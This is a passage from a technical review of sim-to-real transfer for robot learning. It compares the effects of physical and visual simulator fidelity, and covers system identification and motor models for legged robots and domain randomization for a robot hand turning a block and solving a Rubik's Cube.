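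The changes to gravity and friction also partly cancel. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of $mg/(2\mu)$. For a 200-gram cup, this is about 2 newtons with normal physics and 5 newtons with the distorted values, and many grippers can supply either. A slow lift could therefore succeed with nearly the same motion under both settings. A fast swing needs a much firmer grip when friction is so low, which may be why the hammer task lost about three-quarters of its successes while stacking bowls lost only 6%.

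The experiment shows that imitating scripted demonstrations can still work when the simulated physics is very inaccurate. It does not show how much policies would improve with more accurate physics, because no condition was more accurate than RoboTwin's ordinary settings, and the researchers did not measure how closely those settings matched the real objects.

Some of the largest gains came from varying the camera position and table height, which makes neither the images nor the physics more realistic. Without any randomization, the policies succeeded in 7% of real trials on average. Randomizing the lighting raised this to 13%, and randomizing the background raised it to 15%. Varying the camera position by up to one centimetre raised it to 21%, and varying the table height by up to three centimetres raised it to 27%. Unlike a new texture, a higher table requires the arm to stop sooner, so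 the policy has to learn how the image relates to the movement.

*AffordSim* (2026) reports a similar result for a real robot putting a banana on a plate. Four policies averaged 30% success after training with varied backgrounds, object positions and lighting. Without the varied lighting they averaged 27.5%, and without the varied positions 5%. Each policy had ten trials per condition, so the small effect of lighting could be noise, but the larger effect of position is less likely to be.

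### Navigation with simplified motion

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, asked whether training a robot to navigate requires detailed physics simulation. A four-legged robot must reach given coordinates up to 30 metres away in an unfamiliar building. It sees through a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. The policy sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds once a second.

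In the dynamic version of the simulator, a controller converted each command into leg torques 240 times a second, and the Bullet engine computed the contact between feet and floor. The kinematic version left out the legs and moved the robot directly to the position the command implied, or kept it in place if the move would cause a collision. Policies in both versions learned from the same kind of depth images through reinforcement learning, so the study compares levels of physical fidelity and does not test visual realism.

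The kinematic policies usually did better even in simulated tests with full contact physics, which they had never encountered. For the small A1 robot, kinematic policies trained in the iGibson simulator reached the goal in 62.1% of tests, compared with 24.2% for dynamic policies, which were trained with full physics. On a larger real robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, the kinematic policy completed all five test routes, while the dynamic policies completed 20% to 60% of them. Over three training runs, the kinematic policies succeeded every time, while the dynamic policies had average success rates of 40% with one simulator and about two-thirds with the other.

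The kinematic policy did better partly because its simulation ran faster. The simulator didn't have to compute the A1's leg movements, so the policy collected 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the dynamic policy collected 50 million in seven. Truong and colleagues consider this difference in experience a main cause of the kinematic policy's 12-percentage-point lead in tests with full physics.

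A dynamic policy for the A1 scored 49.8% in Habitat, the simulator it had trained in, but only 22.3% in iGibson, though both use the Bullet engine. Simulation speed cannot explain this drop; the policy had apparently learned details of Habitat that did not hold in iGibson. On the real Spot, dynamic policies also commanded unusually low speeds. Truong and colleagues suggest that the simulated legs became unstable at speeds the real legs could handle.

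The study does not show how much each effect contributed, because the policies had equal training time in most comparisons but never an equal amount of experience. The leg controller also complicates the results, because the dynamic policies trained with one controller and the main tests used a better one that was too slow for training. When Truong and colleagues repeated the tests with the original controller, the kinematic policies still won in every case except the A1 trained in iGibson, the case with the large gap of 62.1% to 24.2%.

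The simpler physics favoured by this result is not necessarily less accurate. The policy's action here is a speed command, so physical fidelity depends on how well the simulator predicts where that command takes the robot. Spot's own controller follows such commands well, but its code is not public, so a simulator that computes every footfall has to use a different controller. Moving the simulated robot straight to its destination may predict Spot's position better. This is consistent with value equivalence, under which errors in leg motion do not matter if they leave the value of each route unchanged.

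Truong and colleagues then made the simple simulator more faithful. They commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds, recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual speeds, and added similar errors during training. Success on the real robot stayed at 100%, and a score for how direct the routes were rose from about 83% to as much as 89%. A small amount of measured physics was useful once it described how the robot responds to the speed commands the policy gives.

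Some errors in a simplified simulator still matter. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) describes navigation agents that exploited a simulator in which a robot could slide along walls after hitting them, so their simulated scores poorly predicted performance on real robots. Truong and colleagues avoided this by stopping the robot at every collision. They limit their argument to tasks with high-level actions, such as navigation or simple rearrangement, and say accurate simulators are essential for controlling legs and dexterous hands.

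For some object-handling tasks, developers can leave out contact simulation, as Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did in *Real2Render2Real*, the rendering method described at the start of this reference. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) proposes a compromise for reinforcement learning. A policy first learns in an easier simulator, where the limits of the real hardware do not restrict exploration. A second network learns to predict the poses this policy moves through, and those poses guide the training of another policy in a more realistic simulator. The robot therefore discovers a behaviour under simple physics before learning the motor commands for it under realistic physics.

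### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. Friction affects a pushed block throughout its motion, while a navigation policy that commands only speeds can leave the contact between feet and floor to another controller. Wei and colleagues predicted that inaccurate physics would do less harm when a robot holds the object firmly. Jin and colleagues' cup and bowl tasks fit that prediction, since distorted physics reduced success only slightly. In their hammer and bottle tasks, distorted physics eliminated at least half the successes, but even there low-quality images did more harm. Lei and colleagues also found that physics had large effects in tasks with grasping.

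The benefit of visual realism also depends on the robot's sensors. Truong and colleagues used a depth camera, which does not record colour or texture, so photorealistic surfaces could not have helped much. Jin and colleagues' model used a single colour camera and image encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. Such a network may respond more reliably to realistic renderings.

A bigger difference is that Wei and colleagues trained their policies on fifty demonstrations from the test environment, so the policies relied less on simulated images to learn what it looked like. Jin and colleagues' policies received no real images until the test, which made rendering quality far more important.

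Physical accuracy also matters because of how co-trained policies use simulated data. Wei and colleagues compared one policy's actions with its training examples and found that, on the real robot, its actions mostly resembled the real demonstrations but resembled simulated ones in situations the real ones did not cover. In those situations, the robot depends on how accurately the simulator modeled the effects of its actions.

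Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, show how much real demonstrations can compensate for an imperfect simulator. Their method, RL-Co, first trains a vision-language-action model on real and simulated demonstrations together. The model then practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, with an added penalty for departing from the real demonstrations:

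$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta L_{\text{real}}.$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the simulated rewards rise, $L_{\text{real}}$ measures the error in reproducing the real actions, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The simulated objects, textures and lighting did not closely match the real ones, and most physics settings were defaults.

The model $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 27% of real trials across four tasks after training on real data alone, 46% after ordinary co-training and 66% after RL-Co. The corresponding rates for OpenVLA were 9%, 40% and 64%. On the task of picking up an object and placing it in a bowl, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 81% with RL-Co, but only 6% with the same procedure without real demonstrations. A version trained only in simulation, with many random textures, reached 11%.

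These results fit the idea that real demonstrations reduce the need for realistic images, but they do not isolate that effect, because real demonstrations also contain real contact and real motor behaviour. The simulator also matched the real setup in some respects. Shi and colleagues aligned the virtual camera with the real one and tuned the simulated arm until it stayed within about 2 cm of a recorded real movement. They tested only one trained copy of each model per condition, so another training run might give somewhat different scores.

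The training method may matter as much as the real data. Jin and colleagues distorted the physics only for policies that copied demonstrations. Unlike reinforcement learning, this kind of training doesn't search for errors in the simulated physics that increase reward. *ConCent* (2026) reports that policies trained by reinforcement learning often exploit unrealistic contacts. Its method restricts the policy to the kinds of contact seen in one real demonstration, and the resulting policies for picking up and inserting objects transferred more reliably than those trained by unrestricted reinforcement learning.

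Jin and colleagues' other results show that reinforcement learning can still transfer from an uncalibrated simulator. Reinforcement learning in RoboTwin raised average success on real robots from 5.6% to 33.4%, or to 42.8% with domain randomization. They did not repeat this training with the distorted gravity and friction. That would directly test whether imitation had protected their policies from the bad physics.

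The errors also differ in size, which makes the comparison harder. Jin and colleagues made an enormous change to physical values that their demonstrations may barely have used, while Wei and colleagues made a more moderate change to the motion their whole task depended on. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* argues that system identification has already dealt effectively with the physical gap and that researchers have neglected the visual one. If that is true of a particular simulator, better images will bring a larger gain than better physics, but this would not follow for a simulator with poorly measured contacts.

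### Calibrating both to a real robot

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used calibration errors that could occur in an ordinary laboratory. Their robot hand picks objects from a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. For one simulator, they measured the wrist cameras' properties, the equipment positions and the motor response. For the other, they relied on tape measurements, nominal dimensions and the manufacturers' default settings, which left the simulated belt 14 mm too low and about 30 mm off horizontally.

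The study also varied whether the simulated movements were adapted from human demonstrations or generated by a motion planner. Each policy learned from 100 real demonstrations and about 1,500 simulated ones, then attempted 50 real trials. Calibration raised success by 18 percentage points on average, and adapting human demonstrations raised it by 10. Policies succeeded in 86% of trials with both and 58% with neither, which is only slightly more than the 52% achieved by training on real data alone.

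Liu and colleagues describe the conflict between the pushing and vision-language-action studies, but their experiment cannot resolve it because calibration changed the cameras, geometry and motor response together. Mass, friction and contact settings stayed the same in both simulators. Under red light, policies from the calibrated simulator succeeded in 10 of 16 trials, and those from the other simulator succeeded in 3. With a faster belt, which should make errors in motor timing matter more, the scores were 14 and 12 of 16. The larger difference under red light suggests that part of the benefit was visual, but the samples are small.

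The robot's recoveries resembled what Wei and colleagues had seen. In one trial, a policy approached an object as a human operator would, missed it, and then accelerated backwards along the belt to catch it. That motion was characteristic of the planner's simulated data, whereas the human demonstrations contained few recoveries because the researchers had discarded failed attempts. The policy was trained with data from the uncalibrated simulator, so a roughly correct simulation was enough for that catch. In other trials, policies trained on uncalibrated, planner-generated data grasped the object but failed to release it or missed the bin.

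Liu and colleagues also tried improving only the images, using a video model to make simulated scenes look more like real camera footage. Policies trained on 25 real demonstrations and 75 of these altered simulations succeeded in 17 of 24 trials. This was about the same as a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations, which succeeded in 16. They did not report a score for the same mixture with the original simulated images, so we don't know how much the better images helped.

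## Walking robots trained in simulators fitted to the machine

Many walking policies use no camera. They receive joint angles and speeds from encoders in the legs, and tilt and rotation from a motion sensor in the body, so the quality of the simulator's rendering does not affect them. Apart from noise and delay in the sensors, transfer to the real robot depends on how well the simulator models the robot's dynamics. These policies therefore show how much physical errors can matter on their own, but not how physical errors compare with visual ones.

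Unlike the navigation policies in the previous section, a walking policy controls the legs itself. It usually outputs a target angle $q^*$ for each joint, and a simple controller converts this into a torque:

$$\tau=K_p(q^*-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ is its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. If $K_p$ is 55 newton-metres per radian and the joint is turning at 5 radians per second, a controller using an angle that is 20 milliseconds old has the angle wrong by 0.1 radians and the $K_p$ term of the torque wrong by 5.5 newton-metres. A simulator without the delay would train the policy on the wrong forces.

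Developers can reduce these errors by fitting the simulator's parameters to recordings of the robot, by replacing the motor equations with a trained network, or by learning a correction to the commands sent to the simulator. A policy can also estimate the conditions while it walks, which requires no fitting.

### Fitting parameters to recorded motion

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, attached a 4.7 kg payload to the Go2, a four-legged robot from Unitree. The payload was about a third of the robot's weight. They recorded the robot with motion capture and its own joint sensors while it ran existing walking policies, then cut the recordings into clips of varying length. For each clip, the simulator starts in the recorded state and receives the recorded commands. Leaving out the weights on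 individual terms, the fit minimises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\text{clips}}\sum_t\big\|x_t^{\text{real}}-x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big\|^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

The state $x$ covers the position, orientation and speed of the body and joints. The parameters $\theta$ are the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of the robot's body, plus a constant for each type of leg motor. The last term keeps the parameters near their nominal values $\theta_0$. The clips need to be long enough for slow errors to build up, but short enough that the simulated robot stays close enough to the real one for a useful comparison. An evolutionary search runs many parameter sets in parallel and concentrates the next batch around those with the lowest error, so the simulator doesn't have to supply derivatives.

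The motor constant $\kappa$ describes how real motors fall short at high torque:

$$\tau_{\text{actual}}=\kappa\tanh\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{requested}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

With $\kappa=25$ newton-metres, close to the fitted values, a request for 5 newton-metres produces 4.9, but a request for 25 produces only 19.

The recorded motions also have to reveal the parameters. A robot that trots straight ahead hardly rolls from side to side, so its path contains little information about its resistance to rolling. Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore added a second stage that searches for more informative motions using the Fisher information matrix,

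$$F\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top},$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $\sigma$ is the noise level. $F$ is large when a small change in the parameters would change the motion noticeably. By a standard result, the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the inverse of $F$. For a single parameter, a motion that is twice as sensitive to it cuts the lowest possible variance to a quarter.

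The search selects speeds, body tilts and gaits for an existing policy to carry out in runs of about 40 seconds, because controlling the motors directly could produce erratic movements. The selected runs were faster than those from the first stage and contained more pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together.

The table gives the resulting policies' errors on the real Go2, scaled so that a policy trained with nominal parameters and ordinary randomization has an error of 1.

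| Task | Wider randomization | First stage of fitting | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump 0.85 m forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn 135° | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The nominal simulator already included the payload, so the improvement did not come from adding its weight. Wider randomization made both jumps much less accurate, as Liu warned it could. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, Sobanbabu and colleagues ran only the first stage, because exploratory motions are riskier on a robot that falls easily. The error there was 13% below the baseline, a much smaller improvement.

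A simulator can predict the robot's motion better even if its parameters are wrong. The fit added only 2.44 kg for the 4.7 kg payload and raised the body's inertia about one horizontal axis almost sixteenfold, which the payload's shape does not explain. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the motions still did not include enough rolling and pitching. A developer who later removed the payload and subtracted 4.7 kg from the fitted mass would make the simulated body more than 2 kg too light. The friction values fitted to the cube tosses were similarly unreliable as measurements.

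The form of the equations also mattered. In a separate comparison on the forward jump, the saturating motor formula reduced the error to 0.55 times the error with ideal motors, while a formula that multiplied every torque by a constant raised it to 1.30 times.

Other methods also fit friction and delay. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fixes the robot's body in place and records its legs moving in the air, so errors in simulated ground contact cannot distort the fit. It estimates four values for each joint: damping, friction, an angle offset and armature (the extra inertia from the spinning motor). It also estimates one command delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints.

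*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) extends this kind of fitting to the Booster K1 humanoid, fitting 60 parameters that include torque lag and the loss of motor strength at speed. The fitted simulators predicted new recordings better than the nominal simulator did, but this comparison did not test a trained policy. Many robots lack torque sensors, but *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) shows how to fit a motor model from joint-encoder readings alone.

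### Replacing the motor equations with a network

Parameter fitting works poorly when engineers cannot write down an adequate equation. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, has a spring between the motor and the leg at each of its 12 joints, along with several layers of control software. An earlier model of its motors had nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the motor equations with a small neural network and did not change the rest of the physics engine.

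The network predicts a joint's torque from the joint's speed and the difference between its target and actual angles, each taken now and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The earlier values give it indirect information about quantities the sensors do not measure, such as the motor's own speed. Hwangbo and colleagues trained it by supervised learning to reproduce measured torques. For the training data, they moved the robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles per second, made the feet touch and leave the ground, and disturbed the robot by hand. They collected over a million samples in less than four minutes by recording all 12 joints 400 times a second.

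On recordings kept out of training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres. An ideal motor model, which assumes the motor delivers any requested torque instantly, had an error of 3.55. On motions from the walking policies trained later, the network's error rose to 0.97 and the ideal model's to 5.74.

The researchers then trained policies in the same way with two other motor models. One was the ideal motor, and the other used the actual control software with measured parameters, which they had tuned for more than a week. On the real ANYmal, both policies fell before completing a step. The legs shook violently, probably because the models did not represent the delays properly. The policies trained with the network walked, got up from all nine fallen positions tested, and ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

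This is some of the clearest evidence for the weak claim that inadequate physics can prevent transfer, because the policies used no images and only the motor model differed. But a springy joint is unusually hard to model, so the result does not mean that every walking robot needs a motor network. A later policy for the simpler A1 crossed a wooden floor without any calibration of its simulator.

### Learning corrections to the robot's commands

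Instead of modelling the motors from scratch, a network can correct an existing simulator. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, first trained policies in simulation to make the G1 imitate human movements. They ran the policies on the real robot, recorded the motion, and replayed the recorded actions in the simulator. The simulated robot drifted away from the real one, and a second network, the delta-action model, learned to change the actions so that it stayed closer:

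$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The network receives the robot's state and action and outputs the change $\Delta$. Reinforcement learning rewards it for bringing the simulated bodies and joints closer to their recorded positions and speeds, and penalises large changes. For example, if the simulated legs are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can no longer make a jump that the real one can't.

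Gao and colleagues then froze the delta-action model and continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator. They removed the model before running the policy on the robot, because the real motors already have the weaknesses it imitates.

The data were hard to collect. The movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. Retraining reduced the average error in body position on the only two motions they measured. The error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, which was in the training data, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration, which was not.

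"ASAP: Aligning Simulation and Real-World Physics for Learning Agile Humanoid Skills" compared its delta-action model with the alternatives only between simulators, using Isaac Sim or Genesis in place of the real world. When one second of Isaac Sim motion was replayed in Isaac Gym, the average position error was 81 mm with no correction, 78 mm after system identification and 38 mm with the delta-action model. A network that corrected the next state instead of the action had an average error of 68 mm, and its errors grew as the replay continued. The delta-action model may have been more stable because a corrected action still passes through the physics engine. System identification covered only body mass, centre of mass and controller gains, so fitting more parameters might have reduced its error further.

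*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for motion capture. Its correction for the G1 uses each joint's speed and target error over the last 60 milliseconds and was trained on 6.5 minutes of walking. As in *ASAP*, training minimises the difference between replayed and recorded motion.

Each replay has to start with the right forces under the feet. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a simulated foot must sink slightly into the floor before the floor supports it. In Fey and colleagues' model, raising the body by 2 mm roughly halved the upward force on the feet. If a replay started at the wrong height, the network would compensate for that error instead of for the motors. Fey and colleagues therefore trained other networks in simulation to estimate, from joint and body sensors, the foot position that would produce the right force.

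The correction reduced torque use by 20% when the robot ran, although both the corrected and the uncorrected policy kept to the commanded speeds. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds, while the corrected one completed the course. When the robot had to pull on a force gauge with a set force, the correction reduced the error by 43%. Both policies could also imitate a recorded jump, but after further training for greater height, only the corrected one landed safely. This would be expected if the extra training had exploited errors in the motor model.

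The uncorrected policies benefited from additional randomization, and their failures would not have been obvious in a video of ordinary running. This helps reconcile these findings with *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), in which a policy transferred to the G1 without a special procedure to match the simulator to the robot. The robot danced, crouched and kept its balance when people pushed it. A standard simulator can evidently be good enough to reproduce many movements. Fey and colleagues agree that simple motor models may be enough for slow behaviour and that running, landing and pressing with a set force need better ones.

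### Adapting while walking

A fitted simulator describes the robot and ground as they were during the recording. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) instead trained a policy in two phases to adjust to new conditions within a fraction of a second.

In the first, the simulator varies 17 quantities, including friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height. One network compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t$, and the walking policy uses these along with the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. The real robot cannot measure the 17 quantities, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last half-second of states and actions. It minimises

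$$\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the estimate. This works because a joint responds differently to the same command when the robot is carrying a load or slipping. On the robot, the estimate updates 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

In simulated tests under changing conditions, the adaptive policy succeeded 73.5% of the time, close to the 76.2% of a policy given the true $z_t$. A policy trained with randomized dynamics alone succeeded 62.4% of the time, and a version that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly succeeded 56.5% of the time. Different combinations of mass, friction and motor strength can have the same effect on the motion, so the quantities may be impossible to separate, but the policy doesn't need their individual values to respond correctly. The benefit of using recent motion fits Chen and colleagues' theory of domain randomization.

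The real A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked over a memory-foam mattress in every trial, though the simulator had no soft ground. It also carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. With adaptation switched off, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but did not move forward. Most indoor tests had only five trials. Kumar and colleagues did not run the randomization-only or parameter-estimating policies on the robot because they wanted to avoid damaging it.

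These results weaken the case for calibrating every simulator precisely, but the adaptive policy still learned from simulated physics, and its training had to vary the right physical quantities widely enough. The policy also adapts only after the robot's motion has changed, so a sudden drop on a staircase could make the robot fall before the policy adjusts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a truly reliable walking robot also needs vision. The accuracy of simulated images would matter again for such a robot.

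### SuperMimic and the errors it inherits

In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the G1 humanoid to track a large library of human movements, using a neural network model of the robot's motion in place of a physics engine. The model learns from examples generated by an engine, MuJoCo Warp, to predict the robot's next state from its current state, the action and a few physical parameters. It runs more than ten times as fast as the engine.

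Training minimises the squared difference between the network's predictions and the engine's states over eight consecutive steps. Because the network is differentiable, the policy can learn from exact gradients of the predicted reward over the next 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. A second network estimates the reward after that. Meanwhile, the improved policy is run repeatedly in the physics engine to collect new examples.

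After three hours on one graphics processor, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 simulated motions. SONIC, an earlier tracker that had trained for seven days on 128 processors of a different type, failed on 179. After 9.8 hours on two processors, SuperMimic had no failures. The motions came from the training library, so the counts do not measure how well the policy handles new ones.

On a real G1, the same policy performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips without being tuned for each motion. This is good evidence that a policy trained through a learned model can produce demanding movements on hardware. However, Liao and colleagues report no success rates or tracking errors for the real robot, so the size of the sim-to-real gap is unknown.

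The learned model inherits the engine's systematic errors because its training treats the engine's output as correct. With the $L_1$ distance from the simulation lemma,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{learned model, reality}}\le\varepsilon_{\text{learned model, engine}}+\varepsilon_{\text{engine, reality}}.$$

Training reduces the first term on the right but not the second. If a planted foot creeps in MuJoCo Warp, an accurate learned model will reproduce the creep. It will also lack any motor lag, gear play or bending that the simulated G1 lacks. New examples from the engine can reveal that a policy exploits the network's errors, but not that it exploits the engine's.

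Randomization provides some protection. Liao and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2, along with joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, but not motor strength or command delay. They note that the model has learned only from a simulator and suggest refining it with data from a real robot.

The network also adds errors of its own. Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, rebuilt the SuperMimic method and tested the model's gradients, which are used to improve the policy. They shifted the actions slightly along the gradient, then checked how much of the predicted gain appeared in the physics engine. About 96% of the gain appeared when the gradient was smaller than the median, 45% when it was 3 to 10 times the median, and only 1% when it was more than 30 times the median.

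For unchanged actions, the model's predicted return was within 1% of the engine's. A model can therefore predict a motion well and still give the wrong direction for improving it, much as exact gradients are misleading at contact. The largest 0.5% of gradients made up 22% of the total, so a few bad ones had a large influence on training.

Dang and Edelkamp limited each gradient to ten times the median and changed which motions the policy practised. On motions outside the training data, the average score rose from 0.948 to 0.960 out of 1, and the number of test clips with persistent falls dropped from 14–19 to 3–7. They tested this in the engine, not on a robot, so the improvement concerns only the errors the learned model adds.

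### Where the fit stops holding

A fitted simulator is most reliable near the motions used to fit it. For example, recordings of legs moving in the air contain little information about how the motors behave under load, because the legs carry no body weight. How well a correction works for other motions depends partly on what it learns. Fey and colleagues' walking data also improved running and jumping, probably because their network uses only local signals from each joint and doesn't memorise whole movements. Their method still assumes flat ground when it estimates the position of the feet.

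*HumanoidNDM* (2026) argues that adapting a simulator carries a high risk of failure outside the recorded conditions. It instead learns the humanoid's dynamics directly from real runs and keeps updating the policy from them. This avoids a physics engine's errors, but the learned dynamics still depend on which motions the robot has performed.

Hardware also changes after the recording, as springs soften, gears wear, and engineers replace parts. ANYmal's policies worked for more than three months without retraining, despite changes of about 2 kg in the robot's weight and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff. Hwangbo and colleagues had trained them on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and joint positions, which probably helped. A policy that has to land a jump within a few centimetres might tolerate less change.

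Walking on firm, flat ground is also a fairly easy contact problem because the feet mostly stick to the ground, as they did in Le Lidec and colleagues' comparison of contact models. Soft ground is harder. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, the G1 could squat on a mattress with both feet planted, but it would have needed dedicated training to walk on it stably.

SuperMimic trained only on flat ground and without objects. A robot hand has to move objects whose weight, shape and friction may differ each time, often while they slide or roll against several fingers. A motor model fitted to the robot can help the fingers apply the intended force, but it doesn't model how the object will respond.

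## Hands and assembly robots trained with randomised or refined contact

A robot hand that turns a block in its palm constantly makes and breaks contact with it, and small errors in friction or timing can determine whether the block turns or falls. No physics engine computes these contacts exactly. Developers therefore either vary the simulated physics widely, so the policy learns to cope with many kinds of contact, or simulate the contact more precisely. OpenAI relied mainly on variation for its robot hand in 2018 and 2019, and NVIDIA relied mainly on precision for assembly robots, though each group used some of both.

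### Turning a block under randomized physics

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy to turn a block to one target orientation after another in the palm of the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. Their rough MuJoCo simulation applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real fingers, and treated every contact as rigid.

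To compensate, the researchers drew new physical values for each simulated attempt. Masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their starting values, friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. The block's size varied by up to 5%, and motor response, joint limits and gravity also changed. The researchers also imitated effects that the engine omits, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block.

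Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the block fell, when the policy spent 80 seconds on one target, or after 50 targets. The table shows how many targets in a row the hand reached when the researchers removed parts of the randomization from training.

| Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 18.8 | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical values | 3.5 | 2 |
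| No imitation of omitted effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

The best policy reached between 1 and 50 targets, depending on the trial, while the policy trained with fixed physical values never reached more than 7. A motion-capture system tracked the block and fingertips in all these trials, so rendered images did not contribute to the differences. Like the results from ANYmal's motor models, this is evidence that physics alone can determine whether a policy transfers, although the hand policy improved because the simulated physics was made more varied rather than more accurate.

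The policy also needed memory. Two versions without it reached medians of 3.5 and 3 targets. After five seconds of simulated handling, the memory's contents could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. This fits Chen and colleagues' theory that a policy trained in randomized simulations succeeds by identifying which environment it is in.

The same policy still reached a median of only 13 targets in reality, compared with 50 in simulation. Some failures came from details that the simulator lacked even with randomisation, such as a screw hole on the hand that sometimes caught the edge of an object. With a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the researchers had not varied MuJoCo's settings for rolling.

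### Images that were varied but not photorealistic

In other trials, a separate network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras and passed them to the policy. The network trained only on non-photorealistic images from the Unity game engine, with random lighting, camera positions, materials and textures. Its average errors were 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm on real photographs, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on rendered images. The hand still reached a median of 11.5 targets with the cameras, close to the 13 it reached with motion capture.

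However, the variety in the images was essential. In a follow-up project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained one vision network on randomized images and another on images without randomization. The first network's orientation error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality. The second network's error was 4.0 degrees in simulation but 128.8 in reality, which is no better than guessing, since two random orientations differ by about 126.5 degrees on average.

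These results suggest that transfer does not require photographic realism, but they do not show that such realism would have been useless, because neither study tried it. The vision networks also had the narrow task of locating a known object, and the policy never had to choose an action directly from pixels.

### Widening the ranges automatically

In the 2018 work, engineers chose the ranges by hand and repeatedly checked them on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a method called automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter, such as friction, to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and counts the policy's successes. After enough attempts, it moves that edge outwards if the average is above an upper threshold, or back in if the average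 is below a lower one.

The researchers measured the overall amount of variation as

$$H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{\text{high}}-\phi_i^{\text{low}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and the bracket is the width of each range. An increase of 0.69 in $H$ corresponds to a doubling of the typical width. By the end of training on the Rubik's Cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

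They compared the methods on the block-turning task, again with ten real trials per policy.

| Training | Simulated targets (mean) | Real targets (mean) | Real targets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The first two policies had almost the same simulated score, but the one trained with automatically widened ranges did about five times as well on the real hand. The hand-set ranges were at a disadvantage because engineers had tuned them for an earlier version of the equipment. Even the original 2018 policy fell from an average of 18.8 targets to 4.0 when the researchers ran it on the updated hand. With automatic widening, they did not have to retune the ranges after every repair. In the longest run, the typical range was at least twice as wide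 as in the hand-set version.

For the Rubik's Cube, software calculated the moves and the policy carried them out. The test used a fixed scramble of 43 moves, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. It used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When those angles were also estimated from camera images, the hand completed half of the sequence in two trials and never finished it. A policy trained with manually set randomisation ranges completed an average of 1.8 moves.

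Akkaya and colleagues improved their simulation model as well as randomizing it, although the project is often treated as a success for randomization over modelling. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger except the thumb and fitted the simulated joint movements to recordings of the real hand. They report that these changes improved performance significantly. They calibrated the cube only roughly and left the rest to randomization.

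### The price of wide ranges

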